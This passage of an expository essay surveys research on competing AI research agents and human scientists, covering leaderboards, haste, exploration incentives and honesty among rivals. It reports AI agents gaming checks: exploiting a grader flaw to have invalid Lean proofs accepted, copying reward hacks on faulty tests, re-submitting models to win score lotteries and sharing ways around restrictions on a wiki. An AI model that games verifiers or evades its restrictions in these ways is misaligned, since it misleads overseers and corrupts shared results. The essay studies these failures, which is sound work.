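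Taking small steps can be a good strategy. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so they differed only in how they decided what to try next. The simplest agent kept a change only if it improved the score. Its average improvement was 0.192 of the full range of possible scores, almost the same as the 0.193 averaged by the best agent, which explored a branching tree of ideas.

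Despite the near-tie, results differed greatly between tasks. The simple agent ranked first on tasks where many small changes improved the score, but it fell behind most of the others where few did, because it discarded every idea that didn't help immediately. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with small steps and, after a set number of experiments without progress, explores several branches from its best earlier candidates. It averaged 0.208, better than either of the two agents that nearly tied, though the advantage is small and the researchers divided the tasks into the two groups only after seeing the results.

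They also found almost no relationship between how many kinds of solution an agent tried and how well it did. Agents did slightly better if they moved further from the starting program or kept their search to a few main directions. Briefly trying many unrelated ideas may therefore be no more useful than endlessly tweaking one, and an agent has to keep working on a direction that is slow to produce gains.

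*Organon* (2026) describes one search in which small steps helped at first but later stopped helping. The system's agent was managing attempts at a programming contest problem, and the starting score was 3.67 million. Its first five candidates, including two near-total rewrites, all scored lower, so it made a rule that new attempts must keep the working structure of the program they started from. Two of the next six set records, and the best score eventually reached 8.88 million. The next 23 attempts set no record, which the agent attributed to its own rule.

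Cai and colleagues measured how much an agent's score suffers when it stays with one approach. At three points in a run, they started four copies of the agent, gave each about 6% of the total budget, and continued with whichever scored best. The first copies started from nothing, while later ones inherited the agent's files but not its conversation. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run to 0.78, using the same amount of computing. Four separate runs with a quarter of the budget each reached only 0.54, so having several chances doesn't explain the whole gain.

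This is strong evidence that agents left to themselves refine one approach for too long. It doesn't show that they need more patience, because the method drops any copy that isn't ahead after a short trial. It would drop a direction that scored nothing for 60% of the contest, as in the ten-period example. On one of the 13 tasks, which involved breaking a cipher, uninterrupted runs did better on average than runs with the new method. That task may reward continuous work, but a single exception could easily have another cause.

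On at least one EinsteinArena problem, agents stopped short of the best known solution. The platform's record on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, was 0.380871. Bianchi and colleagues mention that another AI system, SimpleTES, later reached 0.380868, so the agents who tried and failed to improve the record had not reached a mathematical limit. We don't know whether they would have found the better solution without a ranking, or whether SimpleTES searched harder.

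### A shared leaderboard with a hidden test

Agents can also pursue a higher score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested for this in ten projects. Each project was an attempt to fix one kind of bad behaviour in a small language model, such as deceiving users or complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method.

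For each of three to five public tests, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. They combined these figures using the geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the tests together. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and a method that doesn't improve one of the tests at all gets zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

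The researchers kept a separate test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the gains were real. In all ten projects, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this test. Methods the researchers chose from among the leaders also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. By contrast, a top method from Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong study had made no clear difference on a larger production model.

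The breadth of the score probably helped. When Chen and colleagues ranked methods on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They repeated this with three larger teams, each working on a different test of resistance to harmful requests, and again found almost no improvement on the tests a team hadn't seen. Every case used a ranking, so what the score measured seems to matter a great deal.

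Agents can also easily raise a safety score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long project on a larger model, the top-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers' rules excluded it because it made the model refuse too often. The best permitted method scored 21.6, so without the check for excessive refusals, the leaderboard would have ranked the excluded method first.

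Even genuine gains can become less valuable near the top of the leaderboard. For two of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the leaderboard in simulated conversations. Another model rated the conversations from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Malicious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
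| Better than about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the model's conversational behaviour came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, so agents competing for first place added little, at least in these two projects. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per project, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or become too small to measure.

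Idea diversity declined only slightly on average while scores kept rising. Even so, most projects settled on one mechanism partway through, and only three kept exploring to the end. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, when the search was slightly more diverse, but early gains are usually easier, so this doesn't show that diversity produced them.

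Starting with more variety didn't help. In one comparison, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. Their methods were more varied at first than those of teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, the team with assigned directions did better. The benefit of assigning directions may depend on whether the agents' own first choice is good.

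A stricter rule, tested in two further runs, had more effect. It let agents train a model only if another AI system judged the proposal surprising enough. On flattery, the best score was higher than in the ordinary run, and on power seeking it was about equal. In simulated conversations, the new method was much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. Requiring novelty didn't lower the best score in either run, which is mild evidence against the idea that agents must choose between unusual work and quick progress.

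Chen and colleagues also tried removing the forum and leaderboard together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On flattery, the best of the first 150 methods closed 23.3% of the gap when agents could see each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these 6.2 points. A version without internet access but with a saved literature review reached 29.4%, well above the full system, which suggests how much luck affected the results.

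The leaderboard ranked methods, and the study describes no reward for an agent that beat the others. The study is good evidence that agents who can see a ranking can produce gains that carry over to new tests, but it offers little evidence about rivals who would lose something by coming second.

### Reporting only the best score

If scores depend partly on luck, an agent can raise its best score without improving anything. Of the 1,601 methods in the alignment study, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had submitted the same model again in the hope of a better result. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard.

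AI companies have done something similar on a much larger scale, with far more at stake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, then publish the best score and withdraw the others. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and their measured ratings differ only by independent chance errors. The highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations above the true one. With a standard deviation of 5 rating points, the company would appear about 10 points better than it is. Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one brings some real improvement, but the published score will still tend to be too high.

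Companies with more data from the Arena could also train their models to do well there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could produce relative performance gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. It concludes that companies were fitting their models to the Arena instead of improving them in general.

This is the clearest case where the ranking itself probably changed what competitors did. Testing many versions and keeping the best is normal development, but hiding the other scores helps a company only if other people see the ranking. How a leaderboard calculates rank may also affect what companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites theoretical work by Donahue and Raghavan in which ranking models by their ordinary win rate can make them more alike, while giving some wins more weight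 can encourage specialisation. It also cites work finding that competition can push developers to differentiate, so a ranking doesn't always reduce diversity.

Operators can limit the role of luck more easily than they can stop agents from chasing quick gains. Parameter Golf's operators asked for statistical evidence, usually several independent runs. EinsteinArena has less need for such a rule where its verifiers are exact.

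## Does competition make human research hasty or timid?

Economists have come closer to isolating the effects of competition on human researchers than anyone has for AI agents. They have studied two effects, haste and timidity. A hasty scientist publishes a result before it is as good as it should be. A timid one works on a safe idea when a riskier one would be worth more on average. A scientist can show either without the other, by rushing a risky project or taking great care over a safe one.

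### When to stop improving a result

A scientist with a promising finding can publish it now or spend another month improving it and risk a rival publishing first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this choice as a race in which researchers make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them before disclosing them.

A simplified version shows how the choice works. Suppose a result is worth 50 after one month of work, 75 after two, 87.5 after three and 93.75 after four. In any month, a rival publishes the same result with probability *h*, which leaves the scientist with nothing. If V(*m*) is the result's value after *m* months, waiting another month is worthwhile when

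V(*m* + 1) × (1 − *h*) > V(*m*).

If *h* is 10%, the scientist should publish after three months. If *h* is 40%, the scientist should publish after one month, when the result is worth only 50.

The right time to publish also depends on what the team that comes second gets. If it still earns a fraction *s* of the result's value, the factor 1 − *h* becomes 1 − *h*(1 − *s*). The citation penalty Hill and Stein measured for scooped teams corresponds to an *s* of about 0.79, which makes it worth waiting three months even if *h* is 40%. A team that expected the larger penalty scientists predict (an *s* of 0.41) would publish after two months. Some haste may therefore come from overestimating the penalty for being scooped.

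Bobtcheff and colleagues show that in the full model, the faster of two researchers also lets ideas mature for longer. This is presumably because a fast researcher has less to fear from a slow rival.

### Important proteins, rushed work

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) also models the earlier decision of whether to start a project. Important projects attract more scientists, so anyone working on one is more likely to have a rival and has more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

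Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the Protein Data Bank. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using only facts scientists could have known before starting, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough guide to what scientists thought was important.

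Quality is usually much harder to measure than importance, but the archive calculates or checks several measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined three: how fine a detail the experimental data resolve, how well the proposed structure fits data the scientist had set aside, and how much of the structure bends at implausible angles.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. In ordinary laboratories, the high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race between two teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to take an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile. The time measure starts only when a team collects its X-ray data, so it leaves out growing the protein crystals, which is often the slowest part.

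Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality. The effect shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose important topics. The quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed could now be due to chance.

Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which had public funding to solve the structures of as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups had less reason to race, since they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, the quality of work on them should have fallen as much in these groups as in other laboratories. It fell less, and the groups spent slightly longer on important proteins.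 The difference in quality implies that competition lowers the quality of important proteins' structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect could be larger, because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project almost certain to have a rival expected to finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six. The drop may be small because respondents didn't want to admit to cutting corners, or because much of the saved time comes from working harder or putting other projects aside. A larger survey of researchers in other fields found similar effects on speed and, in most fields, on checking.

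### When does haste do lasting harm?

A rushed result does little harm if the next person can improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If the biologist had published after 350 species for fear of a rival, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work.

Protein structures are different because improving one usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Suppose a careful structure takes a year and a rough one takes six months. If one team rushes and another later redoes the structure carefully, the two teams together spend a year and a half on what the first team could have done in a year.

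Later teams improved on these structures, and the best available versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement took three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much a structure costs and which repeat structures were attempts to fix a rushed one. The estimate also doesn't subtract the benefits of competition, which may make scientists work harder and publish sooner, so Hill and Stein don't go as far as recommending less competition overall.

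In structural biology, a team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could once usually count on other teams to leave it alone to work out the structure. This protection gave scientists a reason to disclose early and no need to rush afterwards. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

### Smaller samples and credit for coming second

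In fields that rely on statistics, scientists can save time by collecting less data, but smaller samples make real effects harder to detect. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated a population of scientists competing to be the first to get a statistically significant result. Strategies that earned more credit spread through the population without any planning by the scientists, and sample sizes shrank over time.

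Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and a false idea passes the test 5% of the time. That gives 45 false positives. If their samples are large enough to detect 80% of true effects, they also make 80 real discoveries, so 64% of their positive results are correct. If smaller samples detect only 34% of true effects, that share falls to 43%.

Two reforms reduced the problem in the simulation. One gave more credit for second results, a policy known as scoop protection. Journals such as *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* already do this by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published first. The other made each new study more expensive to set up, which discouraged running many small ones. In Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, Tiokhin warns that scoop protection can't ensure reliable research by itself. *How evolution can change science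 for the better* (Russ, 2021) mentions another safeguard, having reviewers look out for studies with samples that are too small.

Scoop protection removes a reason to hurry, but it may not make scientists bolder. A scientist who is sure of getting credit for a modest result, even if another team publishes first, might have less reason to try a project that could produce no result.

### Making failure affordable

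In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how an employer should pay a worker to try new methods. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. The employer sees the results but not which method the worker used.

Suppose the old method succeeds half the time, and a new method has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. A worker has two periods. If she tries the new method in the first, then keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the old method if it fails, she averages 0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025 successes. Using the old method in both periods averages 1.

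| What earns a reward | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Every success, but an early failure ends the job | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Only success in the second period | 0.50 | 0.675 |

*Expected number of rewarded successes*

If every success earns the same reward, the worker has a slight reason to try the new method, but not if it takes even a little extra effort. The threat of dismissal makes the old method the better choice for the worker, although the new one still produces more for an employer that lets the worker continue. Rewarding only later success strongly favours the new method because an early failure no longer lowers the worker's pay.

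More generally, let *p* be the old method's chance of success, *q* the new method's expected chance, and *q*′ its chance of succeeding again after one success. Trying the new method yields more successes over the two periods if

*q* ≥ *p* − *p*(*q*′ − *p*)/(1 + *q*′ − *p*).

The fraction is how much early success is worth giving up for information. With the fraction in the example, a new method is worth trying if its chance of working is at least a third, even though the old method works half the time.

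An employer also has to keep the worker from doing nothing and calling it a failed experiment. Manso shows that the employer can do this most cheaply by paying nothing for success in the first period and rewarding success in the second. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. In some cases, the employer should even pay for early failure, because it is the best evidence that the worker tried something new. The employer must still reward success in the second period, or workers could fail on purpose.

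These schemes work only if workers believe the employer will keep its promises. If pay can depend only on the current period, there may be no way to make them explore. Workers also need prompt feedback, since they can't abandon a bad idea until they know it has failed. Dismissal has mixed effects because it discourages both idleness and experiments.

Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank expected 30% of the experiments to fail, but only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that too many failures would have made it harder to win acceptance within the bank. Permission to fail evidently wasn't enough to overcome the team's worry about how failure would look. Executives then considered raising the target failure rate to 40%.

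### A lemonade stand under five pay schemes

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district. The best location was near a school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so moving there usually lowered profits at first.

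Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Early choices away from the recommended location | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| As above, but low early profits end the game | 47% | 45% |
| As above, with compensation for an early end | 59% | 65% |

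*"Early" means the first ten periods. In the last two rows, the final column leaves out participants whose game ended early.*

People who earned a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those paid only for the last ten periods explored more, and they didn't reduce their effort during the ten unpaid periods. They also made the highest average profit over the whole game, 111 units per period, compared with 102 for people on a fixed wage and 96 for those who earned a share of all profits. People on the fixed wage also lost no money by failing, but they spent less time on their decisions and kept poorer records.

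A threat to end the game early removed most of the benefit of delayed pay, and compensation restored part of it. Participants could avoid an early end by following the old manager's advice, so the threat gave them a reason not to take risks.

The pay scheme could also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted. Ederer and Manso checked this by showing another group two schemes and having each participant roll a die to determine which one they got. Among those who drew the delayed scheme, 69% still ended at the best location. However, the game favoured exploration because the recommended strategy wasn't the best one. If it had been, the people who explored most would have wasted the most time.

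### Long appointments and short grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect among working scientists. It compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similar researchers who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants typically support a specific project for a shorter period, and renewal depends more heavily on early results.

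HHMI chooses exceptionally promising scientists, who would probably do well with any funding, so the researchers drew their main comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time, not just its level.

"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" estimates that appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator increased the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These extra failures are the most informative result, because we would expect more of them, along with more successes, if the scientists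 were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, there should have been fewer failures.

This is weaker evidence than the lemonade experiment. HHMI may have recognised promise that doesn't show up in a publication record, and its appointments also bring prestige and generous funding. The comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of the freedom to fail. Ederer and Manso similarly note that in field studies generally, the incentives people receive may depend on who they are.

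### One strong rival or many

Unlike the lemonade sellers and the HHMI scientists, the designers studied in *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2020) competed directly for a single prize. They submitted logos to online contests, and sponsors rated the logos while each contest was still running. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new logo resembled the designer's earlier ones.

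Designers with a highly rated logo and no strong rivals mostly made small changes to it. More competition led them to try more original designs, but heavy competition led many to stop submitting. Originality was therefore highest when competition was moderate.

Suppose, for example, that you have a good logo, which gets ten tickets in a draw for a prize worth 1. A rival's logo gets one ticket if it is weak and ten if it is good. You can stop, make a variation that costs 0.02 and earns ten more tickets, or try a new idea that costs 0.08. The new idea has a 50% chance of being exceptional. An exceptional logo beats every ordinary one and has the same chance of winning as any other exceptional one. If the new idea isn't exceptional, it earns no tickets.

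| Rival logos | Stop | Make a variation | Try a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| One good | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Six exceptional | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

*Expected prize minus the cost of further work*

In a logo contest against a weak rival, you are already likely to win, so you have little to gain from risking a new idea. Against an equal rival, trying the new idea is the best choice. Against six exceptional logos, even a successful new idea has only a one in seven chance of winning, so it is better to stop.

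Pressure to perform made people timid in the lemonade experiment because participants who faced dismissal only had to do well enough to avoid it, and the safe strategy achieved that. In a winner-take-all contest, only first place is rewarded, so a designer who is likely to finish second loses nothing by finishing last and has more reason to gamble. The ten-period example also showed that ranking agents only at the end can favour risk when there are many rivals.

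### What carries over to AI agents?

The reasons for haste require only a rival, a result that improves with time and some loss from coming second. An AI agent competing for rank can have all three, even though it has no career.

The harm from haste would depend on the task. EinsteinArena resembles the survey of egg proteins, because a rival can download a rough solution and continue from there. The verifier also limits carelessness by giving careless solutions worse scores. Haste is more likely to affect things the verifier doesn't measure, such as clear explanations, readable code and reports of failed attempts. In machine learning, a badly designed training run may be more like a poor protein crystal, because correcting it can mean repeating the whole run.

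The result on small samples should carry over well to AI agents. An agent that tests each method only once can try more methods, but its best score depends more on luck, even if the agent doesn't intend this. If owners copy the leading agent's settings, they will spread hasty methods, much as Tiokhin and colleagues' simulated population did. Parameter Golf's requirement for statistical evidence counteracts this, much as reviewers do when they reject small studies.

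The effect of dismissal should also carry over to AI agents, because an owner can cut off a run's budget. If an owner stops every run that is behind after two hours, only the runs that made quick progress will remain, even if the agents don't know about the rule or care whether they keep running. This weeds out slow directions, much as the threat of dismissal discouraged the lemonade sellers from exploring. An owner could avoid this by guaranteeing some runs a fixed budget and judging them only at the end.

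Other parts of the human evidence apply less well to AI agents. Manso's pay schemes have to overcome the worker's dislike of effort, and a worker who didn't mind effort would want the same thing as the employer. An agent that reliably follows instructions could be told to explore, without delayed rewards or payment for failure. But the owner pays for the computation, so the owner, rather than the agent, may need an incentive to support slow work.

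We also shouldn't expect the human effects to be the same size in agents. Some of the timidity in the lemonade experiment came from risk-averse people, who were especially likely to play safe when they earned a share of all profits. Agents may reproduce some human caution, as the agent that designed image-recognition networks did after a bold idea failed, but the amount could vary between models. The HHMI figures partly reflect the appeal of prestige and the chance to build a laboratory, which don't motivate agents.

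Gross's result probably applies more to owners than to agents. An agent told to continue won't give up just because the competition is strong, but its owner may decide that the contest is no longer worth the expense. Cheaper attempts would change that decision. In the logo example, if a new idea cost 0.01 instead of 0.08, it would be worth trying even against six exceptional rivals.

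## Can rivals trust what they are told?

An agent that receives a rival's finding has to decide whether to believe it. In most models of sharing, a shared result is true by assumption, but competitors also pass on false ones, by mistake or on purpose. Sharing can spread errors as fast as insights, as it did in Parameter Golf when agents copied entries that broke the rules.

### Thirty-four false proofs

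In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean. Clark writes in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, that the statements ranged from simple problems to open conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof its grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

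The researchers asked the agents to collaborate but also made them race to solve each problem. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform permanently closed each problem once an agent had submitted an accepted proof.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents proved 37 of the statements. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it accept invalid proofs. Other agents came across these proofs in the library while looking for good techniques, worked out the trick and used it themselves. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted proofs of the remaining 34 statements, and almost half the proofs in the library were invalid.

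Only 14% of the agents cheated, 9% readily and 5% after hesitating. One of the hesitant agents decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff, because nothing had happened to the agents that ignored it. Others gave up on honest proofs after cheaters repeatedly closed problems that these agents were still working on. Most of the agents (62%) did not notice the cheating before the problems ran out.

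The other 24% refused to cheat and tried to stop the cheating. They audited the library, warned their peers, proposed repairs to the grader and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters. One agent confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, reported it and quit. But nobody was reading the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

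Like EinsteinArena, this platform made every accepted solution public. Agents take acceptance as a sign that a solution is worth copying, so this works well if the verifier is sound but encourages every agent to copy false solutions if it isn't.

The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. The agents' explanations suggest that the race contributed, but we can't tell how much without comparison runs in which problems stayed open.

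Paglieri and colleagues doubt that better graders would be enough, because agents can keep looking for new flaws. They also propose letting agents challenge each other's entries, with increasing penalties for repeated offences. Cutting off communication would have slowed the spread of the trick but also prevented the audits. Agents may find other channels anyway. Clark describes an incident in June in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed only to read the internet. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

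### What happens when an agent sees an accepted cheat?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments measuring how cheating spreads among 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules prohibited writing code that targeted the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

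When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid then planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
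| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

*Share of agents that cheated, by number of accepted cheats in view*

GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate of cheating seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence in their instructions and 4 of 68 without it.

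An accepted cheat can influence an agent by suggesting that the system tolerates cheating and by supplying a method. The first effect is clearly real, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid kept the code the same and only added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The high rate of copying that remained suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

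Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. This may help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers had so little effect, since the grader had accepted the false proofs before anyone objected. A second warning can help further. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

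Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't label any submission as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

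The last comparison is less reliable than the label experiments, because Vaid controlled which agents had cheating neighbours only at the start. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%. Cheating also doesn't always spread, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

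The tasks were all programming problems, most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and no agent gained by finishing ahead of another. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so agents can't use the company behind a rival's model to judge whether to trust it.

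### Agents that checked each other's work

The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 paper by Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, were more careful about what they shared. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories posted studies with their code and data to a common server. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, counts 32 times that agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected a claim before publishing it. Twenty of the laboratory's 62 agents did so at least once. Agents also recalculated main findings from the saved output files, and every claim they tested held up.

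One laboratory started a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found that none of it did what the papers claimed. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

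The journal's referees did much worse when they read only the text. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation, so a reader could learn very little from an objection. When a guest editor turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion.

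Unlike DeepMind's agents, these agents had weeks rather than minutes, a server that kept their code and data, and as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. Nothing in Maier's account suggests that they could lose a prize by admitting a mistake. The first laboratory, which supplied the figures on self-correction, also had a structured process for replicating results. In a blinded comparison, the agents' overall advantage over human papers came entirely from that laboratory. It is therefore uncertain whether agents with rival owners would be as honest without such a process.

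The study also found that agents who could see each other's scores followed an early leader instead of exploring. If that leader's result is wrong, the whole group could waste its work.

### How a rival gains by sending a false number

Nobody has shown that the agents in these studies lied to hurt a rival. The agents that cheated in DeepMind's study did so for credit, and misled others as a side effect. But *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) shows that a competitor can gain from deliberately corrupting what it sends.

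In their simplest model, several players use their own data to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each sends its estimate to a server, which returns the average. A player wants to be accurate but also wants its rivals to be wrong, so its reward is

(average squared error of the others) − λ × (own squared error),

where λ is how much it cares about its own accuracy.

Suppose the true value is 11 and agents A, B and C have estimates of 11, 10 and 12. If they all report honestly, the average is 11. If A reports 17 instead, the average rises to 13. A knows that its lie raised the average by 2, so it subtracts 2 and still gets 11. B and C don't know about the lie, so they use 13 and each have a squared error of 4. A's error is still 0, so lying has put it 4 ahead of each rival.

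B and C could protect themselves by giving the average less weight, but as long as they give it any weight, A can gain by distorting its report more. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which everyone's distortions stay finite, so rational competitors learn nothing useful from each other.

A payment can remove the gain from lying. Each player pays *k* times the squared distance between its report and the average, and the other players share that money equally. If everyone in the example is honest, A pays nothing and receives *k*. If A reports 17, it is 4 away from the average, B is 3 away and C is 1 away. A then pays 16*k* and gets back (9*k* + *k*)/2 = 5*k*, for a net loss of 11*k*. Lying therefore costs A 12*k* and brings a gain of 4, so A should be honest if *k* is more than 1/3. With *N* players, the condition is

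*k* > 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1),

or just 1/80 for ten players, because each one has less influence on the average. When everyone is honest, each player's expected payment is zero, so the scheme doesn't discourage honest players from taking part.

Dorner and colleagues also simulated groups that jointly trained models to recognise handwriting or classify tweets. When the penalty was large enough, a player did best by adding almost no noise to its contributions.

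If players can't exchange money, the server can send a less accurate average to anyone whose report looks suspicious. This deters only players that use the average, since a player that ignored it could send as much noise as it liked. Earlier versions of the paper missed this exception, which Dorner and colleagues found when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean. For the same reason, a group can't easily punish a leading agent that has little to learn from its rivals.

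The scheme suits players that are all estimating the same thing, but it would be a poor way to judge discoveries. A report that contradicts all the others may be the most valuable one, yet its sender would have to pay even if the report was correct. This could easily happen when the other agents run on the same model and make the same mistake. An owner with several accounts could also move the average towards a false value. Dishonesty can persist even without such manipulation. Dorner and colleagues cite an experiment on a related payment scheme in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies although honesty was also an equilibrium.

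### What can a verifier check?

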